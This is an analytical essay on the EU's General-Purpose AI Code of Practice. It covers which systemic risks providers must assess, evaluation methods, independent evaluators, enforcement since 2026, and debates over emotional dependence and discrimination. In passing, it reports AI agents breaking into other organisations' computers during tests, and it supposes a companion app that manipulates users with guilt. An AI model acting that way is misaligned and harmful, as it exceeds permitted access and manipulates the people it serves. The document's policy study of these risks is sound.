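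A provider has a respectable argument for excluding emotional dependence from the risks it assesses. The four-week ChatGPT trial used a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and if people could become dependent on that model, dependence doesn't require today's most advanced capabilities. The opposing argument is that a more capable model remembers more, speaks more naturally and is useful for more of the day, so it gives people more reasons to return. The trial can't show which argument is right, because it didn't compare a weak model with a strong one. It also left cause and effect uncertain, which gives the provider a further reason to doubt that the harm is significant.

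Some emotional dependence might instead count as harmful manipulation, which the provider must always assess. If a companion app used a model to make a large population of users feel guilty whenever they tried to leave, that would look like strategic distortion of their behaviour. Dependence that develops because someone is lonely and the chatbot responds kindly doesn't fit that description, since nobody is trying to distort the person's behaviour.

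The argument for excluding discriminatory advice is that older and smaller models are biased too, perhaps more so. A provider that includes the risk would reply that few people used to ask weak models what salary to demand, and that people and companies rely on a model because it is competent. The Code gives this reply a little support by listing discriminatory bias among the potential sources of systemic risk, which would be odd if its drafters had thought that bias could never qualify. But these are only potential sources, and bias might be listed because it can contribute to one of the four specified risks, for example by making manipulation more effective against some groups.

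A provider could therefore reasonably include or exclude either risk, and two honest providers with similar models could assess different risks. The AI Office can see part of the reasoning because, before release, a signatory must send it a Model Report that describes how the company identified systemic risks and gives reasons for those it identified. The Code doesn't expressly require the report to list each rejected candidate with a reason, but the company must record its key decisions and provide those records on request. A signatory publishes only a summary of the report, without sensitive commercial information, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

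Incident reports can bring a harm that a provider excluded back into its risk assessment. If a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a person's death, the signatory must tell the AI Office within 10 days of learning of it. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, it has 15 days. These deadlines apply whether or not the signatory had identified the risk, and it must take past incidents into account when it next compiles its list of risks. But incident reports tend to miss slow or hidden harms, which probably include most emotional dependence and biased salary advice.

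### How discrimination left the required list

Earlier versions of the Code would have settled the second case in advance. The *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 28 November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among six risks that signatories would treat as systemic. The others were cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, persuasion and manipulation, and the use of models to automate AI research. The second draft, from December 2024, still included large-scale illegal discrimination.

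The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) cut the required list to the four risks that remain today. It moved discrimination to a separate list of risks for possible consideration, which drew public protest. The final text kept the four risks and made all others subject to the three-step procedure, with non-discrimination as one of the examples. Automated AI research is also no longer listed separately, but the final definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models. Discrimination is not included in a definition this way. The closest wording is in the definition of harmful manipulation, which mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

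The third draft also dropped its key performance indicators, which could have given outsiders a common way to judge how well a provider had carried out each commitment. The drafters emphasized reporting more instead, so the AI Office learns much about what a provider has done but has few fixed numbers to measure it against.

The Commission's summary of the rules is a little broader than the Code. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An announcement can't amend the Code, and fundamental rights are already one of the areas from which every provider must draw candidate risks. Still, a provider whose list of systemic risks had nothing to do with fundamental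 rights might expect questions.

### What the Code requires of the methods

Once a provider has identified a systemic risk, it must gather background information, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. Sociotechnical methods appear in the rules for several of these steps, mostly as examples.

Measure 3.1 covers background information that isn't specific to any model. It lists eight kinds of method, beginning with web searches and literature reviews and ending with interviews, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research with ordinary people, including research into how models affect vulnerable groups. The list is joined by "and/or", so the provider chooses the methods that suit the risk. A company assessing emotional dependence could interview lonely teenagers or read existing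 research about them. It has to use what it learns to design its evaluations, so a company that found the four-week trial in a literature review should at least be wary of judging dependence from transcripts alone.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are what the model's set-up allows it to do, such as using tools). Because of the "and/or", an evaluation can comply without measuring any effect on people. The provider chooses the methods, and the measure's examples include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies. Providers must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but their own engineers can do it.

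The provider's discretion is limited because its methods must be appropriate for the risk and "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. For persuasion, this includes experiments that measure how much people change their minds after talking to a model. A provider that assessed harmful manipulation by having a second model grade how persuasive the first model's text is would struggle to claim that it met the standard. It could point to the link between the number of factual claims a model makes and how persuasive it is, but the AI Office would then have to judge whether counting claims is good enough for a new model.

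Evaluations must also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code mentions large enough samples, statistical power and agreement between annotators as signs of internal validity, all of which were weak in some of the studies of real users. A trial as small as the 153-person biology study would give a company a poor basis for ruling out a doubling of risk.

The Code defines external validity as whether results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, which doesn't necessarily require testing with real people. A medical test that gave the model complete case descriptions would lack external validity under this definition, because it would fail to predict the model's answers to people who leave out details, as those in the Oxford study did. But even a test that predicts the model's behaviour perfectly can miss what people do with the answers.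 The Code also lets a provider support external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world, which is easier than making the test more realistic.

Time is another constraint. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. This is enough for a benchmark or a round of red teaming. The four-week chatbot trial would have taken the whole period before anyone analysed the results, and the biology trial took twice as long. The 20 days are a minimum and an example, so a provider can take longer, and arguably must if the method requires it. But a company eager to release its model will find it easier to defend a method that fits within that period.

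#### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring, and it comes closest to requiring evidence about society. Its examples include user feedback, regular dialogue with the people affected, privacy-preserving analysis of usage records, and support for independent scientific studies. A provider must take these into account but doesn't have to use any particular one. If it offers its own products, it has to monitor the model as part of them, so a company with a popular chatbot can't monitor only the model on its own. The information can again be about "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects".

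Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. This access is valuable for red teaming but less useful for studying dependence or employment, because it doesn't include records of who uses the model and how. The obstacles to staged rollouts and to matching usage with payroll records would remain.

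#### Deciding what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a provider sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, usually by defining tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though they may also include its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. For biological weapons, a tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a whole laboratory procedure.

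Capability tiers suit harms that grow as a model gets better at something. They don't suit emotional dependence well, because a provider could make a chatbot encourage more dependence without making it more capable. For risks other than the four it specifies, the Code lets a provider define other criteria when tiers aren't suitable, such as a maximum increase in loneliness over a month compared with people who don't use the product. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so its tiers must refer to capabilities, although a provider could define the capability by its effect on people, for instance as the ability to shift opinions further than a professional campaigner can.

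The provider has to add a safety margin that reflects the weaknesses of its evidence. In principle, this rewards better studies, because a provider with only benchmark scores should leave more room for error than one that has watched people use the model. The provider again has to justify the size of the margin it chooses.

#### How much sociotechnical evaluation this amounts to

The Code does not specifically require a signatory to run a study with human participants for any named risk. It does require the signatory to use the best available methods to evaluate its model for the four specified risks and any others it has identified. If the best method for a risk is an experiment with people, this general standard requires the signatory to run one. The case for requiring one is strongest for harmful manipulation, where the harm is a change in people, and fairly strong for CBRN risks, where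 benchmarks and an uplift study have already given conflicting results. For dependence, discrimination or effects on employment, the duty applies only if the provider first decides that the risk is systemic.

The rules come even less close to requiring providers to measure effects on institutions or the economy. A provider must estimate how probable and severe each identified risk is, but the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". It must also monitor its model after release, but it can satisfy much of that duty with information about how the model behaves. A provider could comply without finding out whether its model had made anyone better or worse off, if the AI Office accepted its methods as state of the art.

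### Who counts as an external evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk the provider has identified. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience evaluating models and be able to keep information secure. They must also not depend on the provider financially, operationally or managerially.

A provider can go without outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it has searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The provider must then show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and that it knows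 of no change likely to increase the risk materially.

The benchmark comparison makes sense for hazardous knowledge, but much less for a harm that depends on tone. Two versions of a chatbot could have identical scores while one flatters its users far more. Flattery is one of the model's tendencies, so the exemption shouldn't apply if the provider knows it has changed and can foresee the harm. But the provider may not know about the change if nobody has tested the new version with users.

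The AI Office has been trying to define who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October 2026, reports that participants liked the proposal but suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Financial independence is hard to achieve in a small field. A testing company that earns most of its income from one AI provider has a reason not to offend that provider. The AI Office describes its position as a current view that may change as the field develops.

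These criteria will also influence which methods outsiders use. A psychologist who has spent years running trials on loneliness has the subject knowledge that the Code requires, but may have no record of evaluating AI models. A team of psychologists and engineers should still be able to qualify, because the Code asks for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with subject knowledge, and it counts human uplift studies as model evaluations. A scoring system that gave most of its points for experience with benchmarks and red teaming would make it harder for such a team to qualify.

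### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. According to EUbusiness, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

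In the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and mitigate risks. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. The Office can use them to test a provider's decision to exclude a risk, but the discussions aren't public.

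The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, though accounts disagree on the day. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI providers in Europe, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right for the first requests, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that they had gone out that week. The confusion may come from a message about enforcement that she posted on LinkedIn the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

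According to both Euractiv and Mondaq, the Commission sent more than 30 requests about copyright and training data. It sent a separate set about safety to an undisclosed number of providers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a safety request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Some reports mix up the two sets. Arab 48, for example, describes the Commission as reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. A request is a way of collecting evidence and doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

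The safety requests deal mainly with how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. They followed a summer when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. But Virkkunen said the Commission also wanted to know how much access providers give to external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. The answers could show whether monitoring under Measure 3.5 covers effects on users or only misuse.

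The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These are well suited to checking whether a model can attack a network or escape its restrictions, but of little use for a long trial with ordinary users. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the AI Office was understaffed, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

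The route for a complaint depends on who is making it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers alleged breaches by a model's provider, including breaches of the rules on systemic risk. Employees of providers and people who work with them can use a confidential whistleblower tool. Members of the public also have a complaint tool, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* limits it to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If a careers service gives an applicant biased salary advice that costs her money, the downstream provider that runs the service can use the downstream providers' channel to complain about the company that supplied the model, but the applicant can't.

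## Should providers alone choose which risks to assess?

A signatory of the Code can decide that harms outside the four specified risks, such as discrimination, damage to mental health and loss of privacy, aren't systemic risks. Critics object to this power to exclude risks, but not to companies looking for risks nobody else has thought of.

### The case for letting providers choose

Providers know more about their models than anyone else. They hold the training data, the unreleased versions and the usage records, so they can notice a new tendency before outsiders have heard of it. Three critics of the Code, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), note in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that providers are often the only people able to check training data for images of child sexual abuse, and conclude that they should have a duty to do so. Two of the three took part in the Code's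 working groups, and the third helped to write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer. Providers' inside knowledge is a good reason to ask them to look for risks, but a weaker reason to let them decide which findings matter.

Fixed lists also go out of date. A list written early in 2022, before ChatGPT, would probably have left out emotional dependence on chatbots. In the opening pages of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs say the Code should be quick to update. They suggest it refer to sources that keep changing, such as incident databases and risk registers, so that providers can pick up new risks without waiting for the Code to be revised.

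The chairs also wanted duties to be proportionate, meaning necessary and no more burdensome than their purpose justifies. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that over-complex rules would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thinks big companies can afford the cost. He worries more that badly aimed duties could damage safety's reputation inside companies and distract staff from more pressing problems, though he doesn't predict that this will happen.

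Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment by the company that hosts many openly available models, objects to the risks that providers must assess and says that requiring them would shut out smaller developers and researchers. This seems unlikely at present, because the chairs say in their statement on the final Code, on the Future of Life Institute page, that they wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. But they also cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and Hugging Face's objection would be stronger if the Commission left the threshold where it is.

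The chairs also had a legal reason. They regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and a voluntary code can explain the law but can't widen it.

Finally, the drafters needed companies to sign, and they were under political pressure. According to a letter from civil society groups, when the drafters explained the third draft, they spoke of making compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that 46 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules shortly before the final text came out.

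Nobody knows how many companies would have refused to sign a Code that required them to assess discrimination. Meta refused to sign even the version without that requirement. The Act also binds companies that don't sign, so when a company refuses, the AI Office loses only detailed commitments and convenience.

### The objections of March 2025

Two weeks after the third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks providers must assess, eight AI Act negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states; and politicians from four party groups. They said they had never intended for assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary.

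They argued that the Code had confused the question of which models need extra scrutiny with the question of which risks their providers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities to answer the first question. Once a model qualifies, they said, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, whether or not the risk comes from those capabilities. Similarly, a law could apply only to factories above a certain size but require each of them to measure all its pollution, including the kinds that small factories also emit.

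The wording of the Act partly supports both sides. The negotiators' letter quotes the part of the definition that lists public health, safety and fundamental rights, but omits the opening words, which support the chairs by defining a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. In the negotiators' favour, the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, cites recital 110 of the Act in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). That recital gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but can't override its articles, and negotiators' later statements count for less than the text they agreed on.

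An example from Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues shows a problem with the chairs' reading. According to DeepSeek, training its R1 model took less computing power than the Act's threshold. The Commission could still designate R1 as a model with systemic risk because of how many people and businesses use it. But if only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities count, the provider of a model designated for its popularity might have little to assess beyond the four required risks. It is hard to see why legislators would cover such models but ignore the harms that come from wide use.

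CDT also argues that some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cites 2024 research that found larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. Newer models may behave differently, but if the pattern has lasted, discrimination would qualify on the looser reading of "specific".

#### Incentives and gaps

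CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, the letter mentioned above, has sixteen signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. The signatories say that the third draft made the discovery of risks optional and left the selection to companies. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, also warns that harms to fundamental rights may go unnoticed if companies can choose which risks to assess.

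Providers have an incentive to leave harms off their list of systemic risks. If a provider classes a harm as a systemic risk, it has to evaluate the model for it, bring in outside evaluators, decide how much of the harm is acceptable and hold the model back if the risk is too high. Leaving the harm off the list avoids all of this and is much less conspicuous than failing a test. This incentive can influence even an honest company, because "specific" and "significant" are open enough to interpretation that a busy team can choose the convenient reading.

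According to the civil society letter, only one of the company frameworks that the drafters drew on made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. In separate comments, the Ada Lovelace Institute saw value in turning existing company practice into a shared standard but regretted that the range of risks had narrowed.

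The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) helps to explain the gaps. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out what could cause them, and then looks for scenarios in which a model would be enough to bring them about. This process can't identify biased salary advice as a risk, however common it is, because nobody would put it on the initial list of catastrophes. xAI starts with malicious use and loss of control. Google, whose framework is organised around "Critical Capability Levels", attributes its choice of risks to "early research" and describes no formal selection method.

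CDT welcomed the third draft's stronger rules on outside evaluation but noted that evaluators only had to test the risks the provider had identified and didn't have to look for others. A company could therefore pass an independent evaluation of every risk on its list even if the list left out the harm its users complained about most.

### What the final Code changed

Gilbert + Tobin describes the final text as an attempt to "split the difference". The table lists the main objections alongside the July 2025 text.

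| Objection to the third draft | Position in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Providers may ignore risks to fundamental rights | Providers must draw on these risks when they list candidates, but may still exclude them after analysis |
| Sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are optional | The Code names both as examples, with the same freedom to exclude them |
| A risk counts only if it is specific to advanced capabilities | Unchanged |
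| Outside evaluators test only the risks on the provider's list | Unchanged |
| Providers have a commercial interest in a short list | They must record key decisions for the AI Office, but nobody approves the list before release |
| Downstream companies learn too little about the model | Providers must answer necessary requests for information, normally within 14 days |

The improvement in the first row is modest. Under the third draft, providers were already supposed to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable. The final Code makes this part of a set procedure and also requires providers to take account of what the AI Office and its scientific panel say. Leading members of the Parliament cautiously welcomed the final Code as a compromise that kept the core protections.

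*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), one vice-chair's unofficial copy of the final text, shows that Appendix 3.5 keeps the limit on outside evaluators. Removing it would add little work, because an evaluator with access to the model could spend a few days reviewing the list of rejected risks before running any tests.

### Can downstream companies assess the risks instead?

According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters moved fundamental rights off the required list because people use general-purpose models in many ways that the provider doesn't know about. They reasoned that the companies that build products with these models should answer for the effects on human rights. CDT quotes the drafters as saying that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would address these risks better.

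The provider of a general-purpose model can't test for some harms before the model is built into a specific tool. For example, whether a recruitment tool treats disabled applicants fairly depends on the questions it asks, the jobs it covers and what the recruiter does with its scores.

Article 27 is the part of the AI Act that best fits the argument. It requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. They have to describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The table applies these rules to five products that could all use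 the same model.

| Product | Is it on the Act's high-risk list? | Does Article 27 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits office's tool for deciding who is eligible | Yes | Yes |
| A bank's tool for scoring borrowers | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary private employer's tool for screening job applications | Yes | No |
| A careers chatbot that suggests what salary to ask for | Probably not | No |
| A text-based companion app | Probably not | No |

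Biased salary advice would arise in the careers chatbot and emotional dependence in the companion app, but Article 27 covers neither. The employer's tool has to meet other high-risk requirements, including risk management by the company that made it. But CDT points out that this company only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. If the bias is in the underlying model, the company may be able to do little about it.

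Leaving downstream companies to find such a bias also wastes effort. If 500 companies build on a model that suggests lower salaries to people with certain names, each would have to discover the same fault, and none could retrain the model. The provider could test for it once. The results wouldn't show how every product behaves, but they would show all 500 companies where to look.

Timing is another problem. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like those in the table. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since August 2026. For 16 months, a provider can therefore leave discrimination to downstream companies that don't yet have to assess it under the Act. Laws against discrimination still apply, but they mostly help people after the harm has happened,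 and an applicant who doesn't know that a chatbot lowered her salary is unlikely to sue.

The other laws the drafters mentioned also have gaps. According to CDT, regulators are still working out how data protection law applies to AI models. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, does not require them to assess fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act requires this only of very large online platforms and search engines, so the requirement does not cover a company that just supplies a model to others.

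The downstream argument therefore justifies giving product makers responsibility for harms that depend on the product, but not excusing providers from testing for tendencies that a model carries into every product.

### What companies chose when they could

In 2025, two leading providers made opposite choices about persuasion within five months of each other. In April, OpenAI dropped it from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and said it would handle the problem by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In September, Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

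OpenAI's reasons had some merit. Its April 2025 framework reserved tracked categories for risks that could cause severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, and emotional dependence fits them worse, since it builds up slowly in one person at a time. A company that applied the criteria faithfully would exclude nearly every social harm, even if there was evidence that the harm was common.

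Later evidence makes the decision look doubtful. In the 2026 experiments, AI models changed opinions more than champion debaters did. The effects mostly faded within months, so OpenAI could still argue that persuasion falls short of its threshold, but persuasion seems worth tracking when models are better at it than the best humans. OpenAI has signed the Code, so in practice it has to assess the risk anyway.

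Google's decision is more encouraging for supporters of provider choice, but it came two months after the final Code required providers to assess harmful manipulation. Google might have made the same decision without the Code, or it might have been preparing to comply.

Signatories have also published work on harms outside the four, though they had no duty to look for them. OpenAI has released figures on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, and researchers have studied conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for signs that people were losing control over their own lives. In 2025, both companies' reports on new models included scores on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, the test in which Singapore's experts found gaps.

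But these publications are product reports and research. A systemic risk assessment under the Code would also require the company to set a level of emotional reliance it considered unacceptable, let independent evaluators test the model, and delay the release if the model exceeded that level. OpenAI's published figures omit the actual failure rates in ordinary use, so outsiders couldn't apply such a limit even if they knew what it was. Signatories may have done more in their confidential reports to the AI Office, but the public can't check.

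### Other ways to draw up the list

#### Categories fixed by law

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act removes most of this choice for large online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four categories of risk at least once a year: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights (including discrimination), harm to elections and public debate, and harm to people's health and well-being, including that of children.

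Even when a fixed list sets the categories of risk that companies must assess, they can still choose which part of each category to examine. CDT cites an early analysis which found that the platforms' first reports concentrated on risks created by users and neglected those created by the design of the platforms' own services, including their algorithms. A platform could write at length about people who post hateful messages but say little about a recommendation system that spreads those messages.

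Even so, a weak chapter on fundamental rights is more useful to a regulator than no chapter. Critics can dispute its specific claims and compare it with what other platforms wrote under the same heading. The Code makes such comparisons difficult for risks outside the four, because one provider may assess discrimination while its competitor doesn't mention it.

#### Lists of catastrophes

American states have set much narrower lists. California's law on the most advanced models, passed in 2025, covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with CBRN weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Legislation in New York and Illinois also focuses on catastrophic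 risks.

Under this approach, companies know what they have to examine, and the rules cover the harms that would be hardest to undo. But the approach excludes most social harms by definition. If biased advice cost two million applicants $600 each, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. California's definition wouldn't cover it, because the loss would come from two million separate conversations and involve none of the listed events.

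Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point to an international list with a broader scope, the Hiroshima code of conduct. This agreement among the G7 countries includes harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks developers should pay attention to, alongside more dramatic dangers. The AI Act's recital on systemic risk draws heavily on it. Like the EU's Code, though, the Hiroshima code is voluntary for companies.

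#### How a list directs attention

A list of risks affects what companies do about the risks that aren't on it. In comments on an earlier draft of the Code, CDT Europe approved of the drafters' intention to leave the list open, but warned that providers would prioritize the risks it named. Assessments share staff and computers, so a company that must test for four risks has less left for a fifth. CDT Europe thought the order also mattered, and asked the drafters either to rank the risks by the strength of the evidence or to say that the order meant nothing.

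There is some sign of this effect. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has published an example safety framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and written for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". A company that started from this framework would have a sound basis for the four required risks, but would have to work out for itself how to assess discrimination or dependence.

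CDT Europe's own ranking shows how quickly such judgements become outdated. CDT Europe considered cyberattacks and biological weapons too speculative to rank first, because there was little evidence that models added much to what existing technology already allowed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, so this objection no longer holds for cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is still mixed. If the drafters had followed the advice and put these risks at the bottom, companies might have been less prepared.

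How a risk is worded matters as much as whether it is listed. The earlier draft listed "large-scale" illegal discrimination. CDT Europe objected that discrimination against a small minority might never affect enough people to count as large-scale, although the purpose of the law is to protect minorities. It also warned against entries that are too broad. Every election campaign tries to persuade people, and much of the knowledge used to make a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. A vague duty to reduce "persuasion" or "misinformation" could lead companies to block legitimate speech and research.

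#### Additions by a regulator or scientific panel

A public body could keep the list up to date. The AI Office and its scientific panel can already publish warnings that signatories have to consider. The chairs wanted to go further and have the safety chapter reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

This would keep lists up to date only if the AI Office noticed new risks in time. In July 2025, the chairs said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, because the staff had too many urgent deadlines. They recommended a separate foresight unit. Even with such a unit, a company could refuse an addition it disliked, because the third draft stated that signatories would have to sign any update before it applied to them. That makes sense for a voluntary code, but a regulator that wanted to bind every provider would need to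 rely on its interpretation of the Act or on a change in the law.

#### Choice with the people affected

People who experience a harm can identify risks that companies and officials would not list, as India's experts did when they added caste to Singapore's exercise. The Code encourages such input, and its recitals recognise that it is important to involve ordinary people and civil society in understanding a model's effects.

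The drafting of the Code shows the limits of consultation. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the chairs received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The third draft still dropped discrimination from the required list, and hundreds of participants could only protest. Affected groups also disagree among themselves, and the best organised are not always those at most risk. Consultation is a good way to find candidate risks, but it protects people only if somebody has to respond to what they say.

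### Who should be able to leave a risk out?

Adding a risk and excluding one need different rules. When a provider adds a risk, it uses knowledge that outsiders lack and takes on extra work, so there is little reason to restrict it. When it excludes one, it saves itself work, and the people who might suffer the harm have no say. The record on persuasion fits this distinction. Google could add manipulation to its framework without anyone's permission, and OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion did less damage than it might have because an outside rule then required that risk to be assessed.

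As a reasonable compromise, a provider could exclude one of the Code's examples only if, before release, it gave the AI Office a written reason and said what evidence would change its mind. The outside evaluators could then comment on the exclusions as well as test the remaining risks. Providers wouldn't have to treat every social harm as systemic, so this would respect the Act's definition even on the chairs' strict reading. A provider would also find it harder to split discrimination into pieces that are each too small to count, because it would have to explain why it excluded discrimination as a whole.

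The burden would be small. The Code names about a dozen examples of risks beyond the four it requires providers to assess. With 5 to 15 providers, the AI Office would receive at most 60 to 180 short explanations for each round of new models, and many would repeat those for the provider's previous model. The Office can already ask for records of these decisions under the Code, so it could try the idea with a few providers before anyone changed the text.

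## Should sociotechnical evaluation be a legal duty?

A legal duty to assess a risk does not necessarily require a provider to study people using its model. For example, a provider could assess manipulation by having one model write persuasive messages and another grade them. Whether the law should require studies of users and society is therefore a separate question from who draws up the list of risks. A short list with strict rules on method could produce better evidence about manipulation than a long list that providers assess with benchmarks.

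### What happens without a duty

The best-known count of evaluations dates from 2023, when Weidinger and colleagues proposed their three layers and collected the published evaluations of social and ethical risk that researchers had applied to generative AI. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these tested capabilities, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The count shows which methods existed but not how often anyone used them, because it gives every published evaluation the same weight. A benchmark that all the large companies run counts no more than a user study that one university ran once.

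Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to 15 December 2023, reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found the same pattern. They give several reasons. AI developers know and like automated benchmarks, and companies mostly publish capability results when they announce a model. Outsiders can prompt a commercial model but usually can't inspect its training data or filters. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite this review as finding that under 6% of evaluations covered human interaction and under 10% covered the wider context. Those look like the 2023 figures with the two categories swapped, possibly by mistake. Either way, more than four in five evaluations tested the model alone.

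According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), evaluations that involved human subjects or several turns of conversation also tended to be red teaming, which assumes that the user is malicious. These counts are now nearly three years old, and the large trials on persuasion, biology and emotional reliance came later.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It scores each from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A 0 means no mention of an evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result, and a 3 enough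 detail for a reader to understand how the result was obtained.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics. A paper that ignored bias would not have entered the sample as a source on bias, while a company report that ignored it scored 0. But 0.77 is still low, since it is less than the score for a vague mention.

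The trend over time is more informative, because it compares developers with their own past. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure covers only four models and the second eleven, but Reuel and colleagues found the same decline within individual companies. These companies had shown that they could report environmental impacts, and then mostly stopped. Bias reporting has also declined, though less steadily. Its average score fell from 1.5 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09.

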